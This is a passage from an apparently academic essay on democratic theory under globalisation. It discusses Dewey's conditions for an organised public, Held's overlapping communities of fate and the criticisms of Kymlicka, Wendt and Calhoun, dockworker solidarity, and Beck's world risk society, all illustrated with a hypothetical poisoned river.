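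A defender of the global reading can reply that Dewey regarded the decay of democracy at home as the main obstacle to democracy abroad, so reviving the neighbourhood would help both. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the passages. Dewey wanted local life open to the rest of the world, and he criticised groups that hold together by shutting others out. His example was a band of robbers, who may be loyal to each other but have to isolate themselves from everyone else.

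Reconciling these passages doesn't make the plan any easier to carry out. If the world's recovery depends on the neighbourhood recovering first, Dewey declined to predict that it would. He also gave little reason to expect good neighbours to care about strangers. The town around the plating factory might hold crowded meetings with excellent conversation and still decide to keep the discharge going. Dewey seems to have believed that the world needed common institutions and that only local attachments could bring them to life, but he did not explain how those attachments would extend to people elsewhere.

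### Five conditions for an organised public

The checklist below for an organised public is a reconstruction from passages in chapters I and IV, since Dewey never drew one up himself. The American farmers serve as a test case.

| Condition | Dewey's words | The farmers in the 1920s |
|---|---|---|
| Serious indirect consequences | "Those indirectly and seriously affected for good or for evil form a group" | Present: events abroad left them with debts they could not pay |
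| Perception | "An inchoate public is capable of organization only when indirect consequences are perceived" | Partly present: they knew that they were in trouble |
| Tracing to the source | The task demands power "to trace them to their source and origin" | Missing: they could not connect low prices with the causes |
| Communication among the affected | "Without such communication the public will remain shadowy and formless" | Uncertain: neighbours could compare debts, but their foreign customers were far away |
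| Agencies able to act | "special agencies and measures must be formed if they are to be attended to" | Inadequate: Congress could help farmers but could not govern European demand |

Dewey often failed to separate perception from tracing, but people can agree that the fish are dying long before anyone suspects the factory. The conditions also don't have to be met in this order. The fishermen may need to talk to each other before any of them realises that the trouble extends beyond his own stretch of water.

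The passage about communication is also about a public that governs itself democratically. The example of England's royal courts suggests that a public can acquire agencies even if its members have never spoken to one another, but such a public will probably have little influence over those agencies.

Dewey called his requirements for a democratic public indispensable, but expressly did not claim that they would suffice. A missing condition can therefore help to explain why no such public appeared, but meeting all five does not guarantee one. He might well have added the restoration of local communal life as a sixth, because he wrote at the end of the book that the public cannot adequately find and identify itself without it. The list leaves this out because fishermen's unions in two countries could hire a chemist together by letter, with the help of an interpreter. They might not stay together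 when they had to pay the chemist, however, and this is the kind of problem that worried Dewey.

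## Held's overlapping communities of fate

Dewey thought that trade and war had tied the world's peoples together without giving them any common way to manage the results. Seventy years later, Held started from much the same observation, but he was less concerned with how publics come to recognize themselves than with how democracy should work across borders. He asked who should take part, and at what level, when a decision in one country changes lives in several others. He called the people affected by such decisions communities of fate, an old phrase that once meant something rather different.

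### From Bauer's nation to Held's world

"Community of fate" translates the German *Schicksalsgemeinschaft*, a term the Austrian socialist Otto Bauer made central to his theory of the nation in *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907). Bauer lived in the Habsburg Empire, where Germans, Czechs, Poles and many others shared one government, and he wanted to explain what made each a nation without appealing to blood or a national spirit. He proposed that people who live through a shared history develop a common character, and that a nation consists of people whom a community of fate has shaped in this way.

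Bauer's community of fate required people to experience events together, in constant contact with each other. English and German workers had both gone through industrialisation, but Bauer thought this gave them only a similar fate. An English worker had more contact with an English factory owner than with a German worker, because the two Englishmen lived in the same town, read the same newspapers and followed the same sports. The sociologist Max Weber put more weight on memory, and thought that political struggles in which people had risked their lives together could bind them more tightly than language or descent.

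Held asked for much less than Bauer and Weber. In the lecture *Democracy and Globalization* (1997), he used "political community of fate" for a people that governs itself, and said that one could no longer locate such a community within the borders of a single state alone. But his "overlapping communities of fate" require only what he later called "the interlinking of the fortunes of cities and countries". Bauer's English and German workers would qualify if a slump in one country cost people their jobs in the other, even if they never communicated. It is easy to read into Held's phrase the closer ties that Bauer and Weber had in mind.

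### Those who decide and those who live with it

Democratic theory has usually assumed that the people who live with a government's decisions are the same people who can vote it out. Held argued that this was becoming less true in two ways. Powerful states were making decisions for other countries' people as well as their own, and elected governments couldn't control much of what happened to their own voters. He found it paradoxical that this was happening just as democracy spread. In the mid-1970s, more than two-thirds of states were authoritarian, but by 1997 fewer than a third were.

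Much of Held's evidence came from finance and business. Foreign exchange dealers were trading more than a trillion dollars a day. They handled more than 55 dollars of currency for every dollar of real trade, up from 11 dollars thirteen or fourteen years earlier. Multinational companies accounted for 70 per cent of world trade. He pointed out that a company can influence a country's government without leaving, because ministers know that it could leave.

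These figures show how much money crosses borders, but they are weaker evidence that voters have lost control. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka discussed this point in *Citizenship in an era of globalization* (1999), a commentary on Held in the collection *Democracy's Edges*, and included a version of it in his book *Politics in the Vernacular*. He describes how a left-wing government in Ontario announced extra public spending to reduce unemployment, then dropped the plan when the financial markets reacted severely. But Canada had run up foreign debts for years, and Kymlicka suspected that it had lost its independence because of them. By 1999 Canada had a budget surplus, and Canadians were seriously discussing a job-creation programme again. He also cites Keith Banting's survey of mostly rich countries, which found that the share of national resources going to social spending was still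 rising slowly.

If Kymlicka is right, governments caused some of the mismatch themselves and can reverse it. His argument is much weaker for pollution, because balancing its budget doesn't help a country stop acid rain from crossing its border. Held considered the environment perhaps the clearest case, and his examples included the atmosphere, the oceans, polluted rivers and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl.

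### Why there are many communities

Held resisted the conclusion that humanity is now one community of fate, because different problems connect different people. In 1997, a sheep farmer in North Wales might still have been under restrictions because of fallout from Chernobyl, which linked his fortunes with those of people in Ukraine and Belarus. The value of the pound linked him with currency dealers in New York and butchers in France. But the butchers had no particular stake in how Ukraine ran its reactors, and hardly anyone in Belarus cared about the price of Welsh lamb. A single body representing all these people would give most of them a say in matters that didn't concern them.

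People in the same community of fate don't necessarily face equal danger or have equal power. Held contrasts politicians, scientists and business people who are at home in the world's capitals with villagers in sub-Saharan Africa, whose lives may depend heavily on global processes they cannot influence. Members of Beck's communities of risk can be unequal in the same ways.

Held didn't expect people to give up their existing loyalties either. According to *Tasks of a Global Civil Society* (Lupel, 2005), Held saw no emerging "common global pool of memories" that could support a single global political community. He was drawn to an idea from the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, who had imagined a modern, secular counterpart of medieval Europe, with overlapping authorities and divided loyalties.

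### Three tests and a failed bank

When authorities overlap, somebody has to decide which of them should handle each problem. In *Democracy and the Global Order*, Held (1995) proposed three tests for this. Extensiveness is the range of people a problem significantly affects, within and across borders. Intensity is how strongly it affects them. Comparative efficiency concerns whether a lower level of government could deal with the problem adequately, in which case a higher one should leave it alone.

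The failure of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki is a useful test of Held's idea. Under the name Icesave, the bank collected savings over the internet from more than 300,000 people in Britain and the Netherlands, about as many people as lived in Iceland. It failed in October 2008. The British and Dutch governments compensated their savers and asked Iceland to repay them about €3.9 billion, or roughly €12,000 for every Icelander. Icelandic voters rejected the repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011.

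| Test | Supervising the bank before it failed | Dividing the losses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extensiveness | Savers and taxpayers in three countries | Taxpayers in the same three countries |
| Intensity | Savers could lose their savings, and Icelanders their economy | Heavy for each Icelander, light for each British or Dutch taxpayer |
| Comparative efficiency | Iceland could not cope alone: its big banks' assets were around ten times its annual output | Each government had reason to favour its own taxpayers |

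The tests fairly clearly support supervision by a European body. They give no reason for a global one, since people in Peru, for example, had no savings in Icesave. For the losses, the tests suggest that Iceland shouldn't have decided alone, but not what should have replaced its referendums. If the three countries had voted as one, nearly 80 million people in Britain and the Netherlands could have outvoted some 320,000 Icelanders, each of whom had far more to lose. A supporter of Held would probably prefer a court. In 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled in Iceland's favour, a decision made above the level of the state but without a public vote.

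In the 1997 lecture, Held gave similar conditions for moving a decision above the state. The people significantly affected must form a cross-border group, lower levels of decision-making must be unable to handle the issue, and democratic legitimacy must be achievable only in a transnational setting. The third condition brings back the boundary problem, because an Icelander and a Dutch saver may disagree about which setting is legitimate.

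### The institutions

Held wanted a Boundary Court to settle disputes about which level should deal with an issue. As Lupel summarises it, the 1995 plan would start with reform of the United Nations and lead to a global parliament, a connected system of courts and an international military force, so that the world would depend less on the armies of a dominant country such as the United States. A "cosmopolitan democratic law" would protect people's rights and their ability to take part in politics at every level.

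In 1995 Held wrote that the sovereign nation-state "would in due course, 'wither away'". Yet in openDemocracy's *From the American Century to a cosmopolitan order*, he writes that the state "does not wither away". The two statements are compatible if the state survives but loses its claim to final authority. Iceland, for example, would still run its schools and police but could not overrule a higher body on matters within that body's authority.

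Lupel objects that Held doesn't explain who could legitimately set this up. Many people would not freely choose it, and some reject the liberal idea of individual autonomy behind it, so introducing it without their agreement would tend to require coercion. Held suggested in 2004 that European social democrats, liberal Americans, developing countries and powerful campaigning organisations might form a coalition for reform. Lupel considers this possible but hard to call likely.

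Archibugi and Held, in *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, reply that nobody needs to impose a grand plan. They expect separate reforms at local, national, regional and global levels to accumulate, partly because institutions copy each other. For example, they regard the International Criminal Court as a step towards holding individuals responsible under international law, though they admit global criminal justice still concentrates on offenders whom no great power protects. They also concede that efforts to make world politics democratic have had "very modest results so far". Gradual reform makes coercion less likely, but it also gives every government many chances to stop.

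### Kymlicka on caring about each other's fate

Held's critics doubted that linked fortunes make a community. Kymlicka agreed that powerful forces cross borders, but argued that the boundaries of a community of fate depend on how people respond to those forces. In his view, people belong to one if they "care about each other's fate, and want to share each other's fate".

Kymlicka's example is the North American Free Trade Agreement, which exposed Canadians, Americans and Mexicans to increasingly similar economic pressures. He saw no evidence that Canadians had come to feel any strong responsibility for the well-being of Mexicans or Americans. Canadians debated among themselves what sort of society they wanted to live in, and Americans and Mexicans held separate debates. The differences between Canadian and American social policy were growing.

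This disagreement is partly about what "community of fate" means. The three countries are one under Held's definition but not under Kymlicka's, and under Bauer's it would depend on how much their people interacted. But the objection does weaken Held's claim that the self-governing community has outgrown the state. Linked fortunes may show that a problem is too large for one state without showing that a larger group is ready to govern itself.

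Kymlicka also gave a reason to think such a group would struggle. Democracy involves discussion before voting, and people can only discuss things properly if they understand and trust each other. He thought political units with their own territory and language were the best forum for this, and perhaps the only one. He supported stronger international enforcement of human rights, but doubted that international organisations could become meaningfully democratic.

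In the openDemocracy essay, Held answers by basing citizenship on shared principles and legal arrangements, so that one person can be a citizen of several communities at once. In another chapter of *Politics in the Vernacular*, Kymlicka had already given a good reason to doubt that this is enough. He observes that Western countries increasingly agree on liberal values, yet their national minorities still demand self-government. Two nations can believe in the same principles and apply them in separate states.

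A better cosmopolitan reply is that people may need a say most when nobody cares about them. Suppose the plating workers on the poisoned river don't care about the rice farmers downstream. The two groups then don't form a community of fate on Kymlicka's definition, but it would be strange if the workers' indifference weakened the farmers' claim against the factory. This supports the farmers' entitlement to a say, but it doesn't show that the workers would accept the result.

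### Wendt on a democracy of states

Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist, was more sympathetic. In *A comment on Held's cosmopolitanism* (1999), his chapter in *Democracy's Edges*, he agrees that globalisation is eroding the idea of political community as a territory with a state, but points out that eroding national communities is not the same as creating transnational ones. People could lose confidence in their own parliament without gaining confidence in a larger one.

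Wendt also thought that Held paid too little attention to sovereignty as an institution. Sovereignty channels the effects of globalisation, and earlier choices limit later ones. In the Icesave dispute, for instance, governments negotiated, although the savers were private individuals. Countries may even join international bodies to show that they are sovereign. Kymlicka reads Latvia's decision to join the Council of Europe in this way, because the Baltic nations had not been free to choose their associates under communism. Wendt therefore expected that, for the foreseeable future, any democracy beyond the state would have states as its members, and he suggested that this might be morally acceptable.

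One objection to the moral suggestion is that if each state has a vote, a dictator casts the vote of the people he oppresses. Archibugi and Held want to avoid this by letting citizens take part in world politics "parallel to and independently from" their own governments.

Held uses a historical comparison to address what is likely. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when religious and civil conflict was tearing parts of Europe apart, a secular state separate from both ruler and church seemed unlikely, yet the idea was well established within 150 to 200 years. This shows that political forms can change a great deal, but not how they will change next. The European Union is better evidence against Wendt. Its member governments negotiate as states, but they also agreed to create a parliament that citizens have elected directly since 1979. States can evidently use their sovereignty to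 set up a democracy of individuals alongside a democracy of states.

The European Union is only one example, and Calhoun advises caution about it. He considers it less democratic than any of its members and notes that it keeps strong boundaries against the rest of the world. The push for integration came largely from the belief that Europeans had to unite to compete with other regions and protect a privileged standard of living. A union with that purpose may create solidarity among Europeans without extending it to outsiders.

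### Calhoun on what holds people together

Calhoun (2002), in *Imagining Solidarity*, distinguishes four ways in which people may be joined:

- **Functional interdependence:** flows of goods and other connections make people depend on each other, whether or not they recognise it.
- **Categorical identities:** people see themselves as members of the same nation, class, race or other category.
- **Direct social relations:** people know each other as particular individuals.
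- **Publics:** people, including strangers, engage with each other through open discussion.

Held's communities of fate involve functional interdependence, which Calhoun says can operate without people being aware of it. This is a much weaker connection than the mutual recognition that he argues democracy has usually depended on. He writes, "Citizens need to be motivated by solidarity, not merely included by law." Calhoun was mainly criticizing the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that loyalty to constitutional principles could unite Europeans, but the point applies equally to Held's cosmopolitan law.

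The best reply comes from Calhoun's own work, in which he denies that solidarity has to exist before public life begins. The American colonists who founded the United States relied largely on an identity they had created through public debate, and he thinks that engagement in public is itself a form of solidarity. If so, the absence of a global people today does not prove that one could never form. Calhoun complains that cosmopolitans say too little about how it would form, and perhaps assume that humanity shares the outlook of people who travel for a living.

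On 15 February 2003, by Lupel's account, as many as 30 million people across several continents marched against the planned invasion of Iraq. They were mostly strangers with a common aim. Lupel thinks the protests contributed to the United States' defeat in the UN Security Council, but the invasion went ahead, and he concludes that no institution existed to turn global opinion into effective action. A cosmopolitan could take this as an argument for building one. But marching for an afternoon is a small burden, so it doesn't show whether the marchers would have accepted heavier ones for each other or for the people of Iraq.

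### Dockworkers and distant strangers

Some dockworkers have accepted heavier burdens, risking their wages and jobs for people they would probably never meet. In 1938, members of the Waterside Workers' Federation at Port Kembla, Australia, refused to load pig iron for Japan, which was at war with China, and held out for about ten weeks. In 1984, members of the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) in San Francisco protested apartheid by refusing to unload South African cargo for eleven days.

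The political scientists John Ahlquist and Margaret Levi tried to explain this kind of behaviour in *In the Interest of Others* (2013). They traced some eighty years of activism by these two unions and compared them with the Teamsters, best known for organising truck drivers, and the International Longshoremen's Association, which represented dockworkers on the Atlantic coast. Both of these American transport unions discouraged political causes unrelated to their members' economic interests. The comparison between the two American dock unions is especially useful because their members did similar work and depended on foreign trade for a living. If interdependence were enough to create solidarity with distant strangers, both unions should have shown it.

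Ahlquist and Levi attribute the difference to leadership and to how the unions governed themselves. Harry Bridges, the Australian who led the ILWU for decades, had radical political aims, but most dockworkers wanted a union for better pay and steadier work. He and his colleagues first had to show that they could provide those things. Foremen had been able to favour their friends when giving out jobs, but the Pacific coast strike of 1934 helped to win a hiring hall that shared out work more fairly. Successes like this made leaders more credible when they asked members to make sacrifices for other causes.

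The union's rules also let members challenge their leaders and argue about what the union should do, which made it easier to trust that a political stoppage wasn't the leaders' private scheme. A man who gave up a day's pay also had good reason to expect the man next to him to do the same. Over time, the activist unions changed what many members believed they could achieve and whom they were willing to help. Ahlquist and Levi call this an expanded community of fate, which is much closer to Kymlicka's use of the phrase than to Held's.

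The study is good evidence that organisation can come before solidarity with strangers. People who joined for higher wages later took part in boycotts on behalf of Chinese civilians and black South Africans. But leaders were not assigned to unions at random. Radical leaders may have succeeded on the Pacific coast partly because workers there were already more willing to follow them, although this would not easily explain why the commitment lasted through generations of new members. The dockworkers also needed some solidarity among themselves to win the 1934 strike, so organisation did not create solidarity from nothing.

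They also had unusual power, since a few hundred people can hold up a ship's cargo, while a few hundred bank customers can do little to a bank. On the poisoned river, a trusted union might persuade the plating workers to accept lower wages while the factory installed filters. The rice farmers would have cleaner water, but like the people of China and South Africa, they would have no vote in the union and no way to hold its members to their promise.

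## Beck's world risk society

Ulrich Beck thought that when people expect a catastrophe that no country can keep out, distant people become part of their lives whether they like it or not, and that this can change what they think they owe one another. The dockworkers who gave up wages for Chinese civilians came to care about strangers by a different route, after years in unions that taught them to trust each other.

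### From sharing goods to sharing harms

Beck published *Risk Society* in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. He argued that politics in industrial societies had mainly been about sharing out goods such as wealth, jobs and healthcare, but was increasingly about sharing out "bads" such as environmental damage (Mythen, *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, 2005). The bads come from the same factories and laboratories as the goods. In his 2008 lecture *World at Risk*, Beck calls them manufactured uncertainties, meaning unintended side effects of technological and economic development. He distinguishes danger, which comes from nature, from risk, which presupposes a decision.

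The distinction is hard to apply to a flood, because rain is natural but people decide to build houses beside the river. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner et al., 2011) collects reflections by nine scholars who studied Beck's work in Munich. One of them, the historian Uwe Lübken, notes that natural disasters played no part in Beck's 1986 book and entered the theory largely because of climate change.

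Industrial societies used insurance to deal with many of their accidents. Beck told the Munich group that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often blamed an injured worker for his own injury, and that insurance offered a technical way of handling such conflicts. If 5 of a factory's 1,000 workers lose a hand each year and each receives £20,000, the owner can cover the payments by setting aside £100 a year per worker. The owner doesn't need to know which workers will be injured, only roughly how many, and past accidents are a good guide to that.

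Beck thought this arrangement broke down for the newer risks. In his later work, he applied the idea to financial crises, terrorism and climate change, and described a "world risk society" in which the expectation of global catastrophe unsettles institutions everywhere. The geographer Heike Egner, another of the Munich scholars, found the first book pessimistic and the later ones surprisingly hopeful.

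### What makes a risk global

Beck identifies three features of global risks. First, they are delocalised, meaning their causes and consequences aren't confined to one place. He applies this to time and to chains of cause and effect as well as to space. Nuclear waste may harm people who haven't been born, and a financial crisis involves so many people that nobody can say exactly who caused it. Second, global risks are incalculable, because nobody has the experience needed to work out their consequences. Third, nobody can compensate the victims, since money can't undo harm such as irreversible climate change. Beck agrees with the French scholar François Ewald that precaution has to replace compensation where compensation fails.

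The poisoned river only partly has these features. The chromium crosses two borders but stays in one river basin, except for what is carried out in rice. A chemist can measure it, and the factory could pay the fishermen for their lost catch, but it could not make up for the damage to their kidneys. Terrorism is also an awkward case. Beck counts it as a global risk, but he admits that terrorists cause catastrophes deliberately, whereas the other risks are side effects of progress.

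A risk, in Beck's sense, is an anticipated catastrophe. The attacks of 11 September 2001 happened in particular places, but people all over the world came to expect another attack that could happen anywhere. Such expectations can affect politics before a catastrophe happens. Beck's example is the Australian election of 2007, in which he thought climate change mattered to voters although few could have experienced its effects directly. He gives no figures for how many votes climate change affected.

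Beck (2012), in *Living in and Coping with World Risk Society*, goes further, claiming that without mass media, symbols and ways of making them visible, risks are "nothing at all". This follows only because he defines risk as the anticipation of harm. People along the river can have chromium in their kidneys before any newspaper mentions it. They are then an exposed population, but if nobody anticipates the harm, Beck's definition does not count it as a risk. The definition also allows for a risk without any real danger, such as the anger of the gods for whom Dewey's temple builders worked. Egner asked Beck whether we live in a risky world mainly because he had invented the notion of risk society. She reports that he partly agreed after a long pause.

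### Who defines a risk and who answers for it

If risks depend on what people expect, it matters whose expectations count. Beck calls the rules, institutions and abilities that settle this "relations of definition". He modelled the term on Karl Marx's "relations of production" because he thought both involve domination. Studying relations of definition means asking who decides whether something is dangerous, who bears responsibility for it, who has a right to information, what counts as proof, and who decides on compensation.

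The rules of proof could decide the whole dispute on the river. Suppose 10 people in a town downstream would normally develop kidney disease over a certain period, but 15 develop it after the factory opens. If nothing else has changed, the chromium caused 5 of the 15 illnesses, but no doctor can tell which. Each patient has a one in three chance of being someone the chromium made ill. If a court makes each patient show that the factory more likely than not caused their illness, all 15 will lose, and the company will pay nothing for the 5 people it made ill. If the company instead had to prove its innocence in each case, it might well lose all 15 on the same facts.

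In *Emancipatory catastrophism*, Beck (2015) uses the term "organised irresponsibility" for a situation in which people who make risky decisions are not accountable to the people affected, who have no real way to take part. He says that people harmed by climate change often have nobody in particular to complain to and can only "howl at the moon".

He had developed the idea in an argument with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who regarded modern society as separate systems that can each deal with a problem only in their own terms. Business deals in prices, politics in majorities, law in guilt and science in truth. Beck, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, accepts much of this description but rejects Luhmann's conclusion that the people who protest are the real source of danger. In the river case, the chemist reports the concentration of chromium, the ministry confirms that it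 is within the limit, the company obeys its permit, and the judge finds that no patient has proved his case. They have all done their jobs, and nobody is responsible for the patients' kidney damage. Giving the farmers a vote on the permit, as Held might recommend, would not by itself change what the judge accepts as proof.

### An unchosen mixing of lives

Beck distinguishes cosmopolitanism from what he calls cosmopolitisation. For a philosopher such as Immanuel Kant, cosmopolitanism was an ideal that people had to adopt consciously and work towards. Cosmopolitisation is the fact that people's lives have become mixed up with those of distant strangers, which they don't choose and may not notice. Beck illustrates this with the global trade in organs. A rich patient may depend on a kidney that a desperate man on another continent sold for very little money. The two are now physically connected,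 but the patient needn't care about the seller or even know who he is. He can also remain a nationalist, and Beck expected that many people in his position would.

So far this is much like what Calhoun calls functional interdependence. But Beck thought that global risks would force people to face their interdependence. He wrote that this kind of cosmopolitanism is "a condition, not a choice". He used "community of risk" for a group that includes both those who make a risky decision and those who live with its consequences, wherever they are. He didn't expect its members to like each other, but he thought governments would cooperate out of self-interest, because no nation can master such problems alone.

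Beck reduced this to the slogan "cooperate or fail". In *Revisiting Risk Society*, the literary scholar Cheryl Lousley objects that talk of "enforced" cosmopolitisation leaves no room for political agency. The slogan also leaves open the possibility that people will fail, and Egner doubts that they would agree on what failing means. Countries reacted differently to the same nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011. Germany turned firmly against nuclear power, while France, Sweden, the United States and even Japan took more moderate positions.

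### From shock to new norms

Beck's theory had been about the bad side effects of good things, but in one of his last articles he argued more hopefully that bad things also have good side effects. He called this emancipatory catastrophism. It begins when people anticipate a catastrophe that would violate norms they hold sacred, perhaps unwritten ones. This gives them an "anthropological shock", the sense that something horrendous has marked their memories for ever and changed their future irrevocably. The shock can lead to a "social catharsis", in which people reflect and connect things they had kept apart. New norms then emerge, and so do new expectations of law and politics.

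Beck's main example is Hurricane Katrina, which hit the coast of Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and flooded much of New Orleans, affecting black and white residents very unequally. Researchers had already documented unequal vulnerability to floods. But according to Beck, environmental justice campaigners and scholars, who object when poor people and minorities bear most of the pollution, began to treat flooding as part of their subject only after Katrina. In 2007, for instance, Quincy Thomas Stewart and Rashawn Ray wrote of a "race flood", comparing how water had entered people's homes with how race had entered American institutions. Beck regards this joining of the discussions about ecology and racism as the catharsis, and the new norm was that who gets flooded is a matter of justice.

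This is reasonable evidence that a disaster changed what some academics and activists wrote about, but it is much weaker evidence of a global norm. Stewart and Ray wrote about racism in the United States, so their work shows Americans re-examining their own history. To show that ideas of environmental justice were spreading, Beck quotes the geographer Gordon Walker, who lists research on South Africa, Taiwan, Sweden and several other places. Three of the nine studies in that passage came out before 2005, so Katrina can't have prompted them. The passage is also about environmental justice in general and has no particular connection to floods.

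The example also starts with an actual catastrophe, while the mechanism is supposed to start with an anticipated one. Beck had explained this in 2008, saying that a globally shared expectation of catastrophe grows out of the experience of a real one. But that limits the theory. People could reflect on Katrina because nearly everyone in the country survived it. If a danger gave no smaller warning and its first occurrence would also be the last, people could be shocked only by imagining it.

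Beck warns that the event doesn't produce catharsis by itself. Catharsis depends on whether "carrier groups", such as activists who bear witness to the suffering of distant people, succeed in what he calls "cultural work". They have to explain what the threat is, who the victims are, how the victims are connected to everyone else, who is responsible and what should happen next. Cultural work can present the same event in different ways. On the river, the fishermen's unions might present the dead fish as the result of letting people run a factory whose waste they never have to drink, while nationalists in the third country might present them as an attack by an old enemy.

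This qualification changes the theory more than Beck seems to have realised. In the same article, he writes that metamorphosis, his term for the wider transformation of the world, is "not affected by power, coercion, agency, ideology, or democracy". Yet carrier groups are agents, and their success presumably depends on money, access to the media and freedom to organise. Perhaps he meant that global risk will change people's outlook whatever anyone does, and that the groups influence only how it changes. Even on that reading, the groups would influence whether people turn towards foreigners or against them.

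Dewey and Beck agree that nothing happens until people perceive a danger, and Beck adds that the perception has to shock them. This may explain why people who have ignored a harm for decades suddenly pay attention to it. But people can be shocked by a harm without learning where it came from, and Dewey complained that newspapers already reported too many accidents as isolated shocks. Dewey's conditions for an organised public also include agencies able to act, whereas Beck's mechanism ends with norms. Beck thought that the expectation of reform was a real achievement "even if it fails at conferences and in politics". In Dewey's terms, people who expect reform but have no means of acting on that expectation are still an inchoate public.

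### Paying to avoid the harm

In *Risk Society*, Beck claimed that the spread of risk would make class less relevant, since risks would increasingly fall on rich and poor alike. Critics answered that class still mattered. The sociologist Dean Curran (2013) goes further in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, arguing that the growth of risk makes class matter more because wealth lets people reduce their exposure.

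Suppose everyone along the river once had free, clean water. One family earned £60,000 a year and another £6,000, but their tap water was the same. Then the chromium arrives, and a good filter costs £1,500 a year. That is 2.5 per cent of the first family's income and 25 per cent of the second's, so the first family buys a filter and the second goes on drinking the water. Their incomes have not changed, but the gap between them now affects their kidneys. If the first family moves away, houses near the river will become cheaper, and people with little money will probably move into them.

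Curran traces Beck's mistake to an "undifferentiated, catastrophic account of risk". Many harms come in degrees, and people with money can pay to reduce their share. He extended the argument to finance in his doctoral thesis, *The Social Production and Distribution of Risk* (2013). The historian Lawrence Culver makes a similar point about countries in *Revisiting Risk Society*. Bavaria was already planning for changes in rainfall and snowmelt, with far more money than Bangladesh could spend. Because climate change doesn't threaten everyone equally, Culver thinks the Cold War better fits Beck's definition of a risk society.

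By 2008, Beck had qualified his original claim. He called risk and social inequality "two sides of the same coin" and said that the poorest people live in the most dangerous places. He was most interested in the inequality between those who take a risk and profit from it and those who suffer the side effects without having had a say. In 2015, he included "risk class" in a list of his concepts. Curran (2018), in *Beck’s creative challenge to class analysis*, describes this as a move from rejecting class to discovering "risk-class".

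Beck also replied to Curran directly, saying that Curran had concentrated on risks to individuals and overlooked systemic ones, which involve governments, science, companies and the media. Buying a household filter, for example, won't make a court recognise an illness. Some years before Curran's article, Beck had argued that the greater a planetary threat is, the less chance even the richest people have of escaping it. This argument is convincing for a catastrophe that would leave no refuge, but Curran is right about harms that come in degrees.

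The inequality between those who produce risks and those who suffer them is also a problem for emancipatory catastrophism. The people who produce a risk are the ones whose behaviour has to change, but if they can protect themselves from it, they have less reason than anyone else to be shocked.

### Fear and emergency rule

Fear of a common danger can also make people close their borders and obey whoever promises to keep them safe. Beck knew this, and one of his examples shows both tendencies. When SARS, a dangerous viral disease, broke out in China, the government at first played it down but later gave way to international pressure. Doctors in Hong Kong and other Asian cities worked with the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control. Beck treats this as proof that a country can gain control of a problem by giving up some of its sovereignty.

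But Beck also quotes the anthropologist Aihwa Ong, who observed that the outbreak gave authoritarian measures new legitimacy. Governments tightened their borders against travellers with fevers. People in Hong Kong criticised their leaders' ineffective initial response, and there was little debate in the region about the loss of civil rights. Beck found something worse in the Asian financial crisis, when people attacked minorities who had been made scapegoats.

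In his 2012 Moscow lecture, Beck described the euro crisis in similar terms. He said that fear of the currency collapsing had given creditor countries, above all Germany, power over debtors such as Greece, and that leaders were bypassing parliaments. He contrasted a "Hegelian" scenario, in which danger leads nations to cooperate, with a "Carl Schmitt" scenario, in which the state of emergency becomes normal. Schmitt was a German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when an emergency exists. Beck admitted that little was known about how the two tendencies combine.

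Beck's main reply was that "nationalism is becoming the enemy of the nation", because a country that insists on acting alone can't protect its own people from a global risk. Even if this is true, people may not support the policies that would work. A nationalist policy can fail for years and keep its supporters, especially if they blame foreigners for the failure. Carrier groups may help explain which scenario happens, but Beck doesn't say why the cosmopolitan groups would win.

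### What would count against the theory

A sceptic may ask what evidence would show that Beck was wrong if global risk can lead to both cooperation and closed borders. Beck counts the hope of reform as an effect of global risk even when reform fails. He says that industries which resist change push forward the transformation "they are trying to hold back". He had earlier suggested that outbreaks of indifference and hatred can be understood as reactions by people who cannot escape a new collective consciousness. Explaining apparent counterexamples as effects of global risk is unlikely to persuade many people.

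Beck wanted his theory to be open to refutation. In the same essay, he criticised theories that nobody could disconfirm and asked for "historical falsification criteria". But his examples are great upheavals that showed older theories were out of date, such as the collapse of the belief that God had ordained the social order. They illustrate more about what would refute Beck's rivals than about what would refute Beck. He also conceded that old and new institutions exist side by side, which allows supporters of competing theories to find confirmation for their own.

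Beck's later reply is better. He says he is studying people's norms as facts, without relying on his own judgment of what they ought to value. Someone could find out whether more people regarded floods as a matter of justice in 2010 than in 2004, whatever governments had done in the meantime. A failed climate conference would not count against this claim, which would only be about what people had come to expect.

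Researchers could test this smaller claim by comparing disasters of similar size in places where carrier groups were free to work and places where they were not. They could ask people before and after each disaster who was responsible and how much they would pay to protect foreigners from the next one. If answers changed just as much where no groups had been active, Beck would be wrong about the need for cultural work. If people became more generous only towards their compatriots, the disaster would have strengthened an existing nation, and the cosmopolitan part of his theory would have failed.

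## From being affected to ruling together

A disaster might lead people to care more about foreigners, as Beck hoped, without giving anyone a right to govern alongside them. An argument that shared danger does create such a right could run as follows:

1. A danger affects everyone.
2. Those affected by a decision should have a say in it.
3. Those with a say in the same decisions form a demos.
4. Therefore humanity is a demos for that danger.

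The conclusion is fairly modest, since it would leave schools and pensions to existing states. But the argument starts with a danger and then switches to decisions, and an earthquake can endanger people without anyone having decided on it. For the conclusion to follow, the first premise has to be that some decision about the danger affects everyone, such as a decision to create it, tolerate it or try to stop it.

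Even then, "everyone" includes people who can't take part. If the chromium stays in the poisoned river's silt for centuries, most of its victims may not have been born yet, so a vote of everyone now alive would leave them out.

### Who counts as affected

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin defends the second premise by asking why existing groups of voters should decide things together. He thinks it is morally arbitrary whom we happen to feel attached to, including people in our own country. In his view, a shared history or territory matters because it intertwines people's interests. If so, strangers whose interests are equally intertwined have the same reason to decide together.

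The chapter "Proximity Principle, Adieu", in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), makes a similar case against defining electorates by territory. People can now affect each other from far away, so living nearby is a much poorer guide to who should vote together than it used to be. The argument for grouping neighbours is that they tend to deal with each other more often than strangers do, on more subjects, more deeply and with more certainty, so standing rules are more efficient for them than bargaining afresh over every dispute. That argument was stronger in a country as closed as Japan was just before Commodore Perry arrived, when nearly everyone who affected the Japanese lived in Japan.

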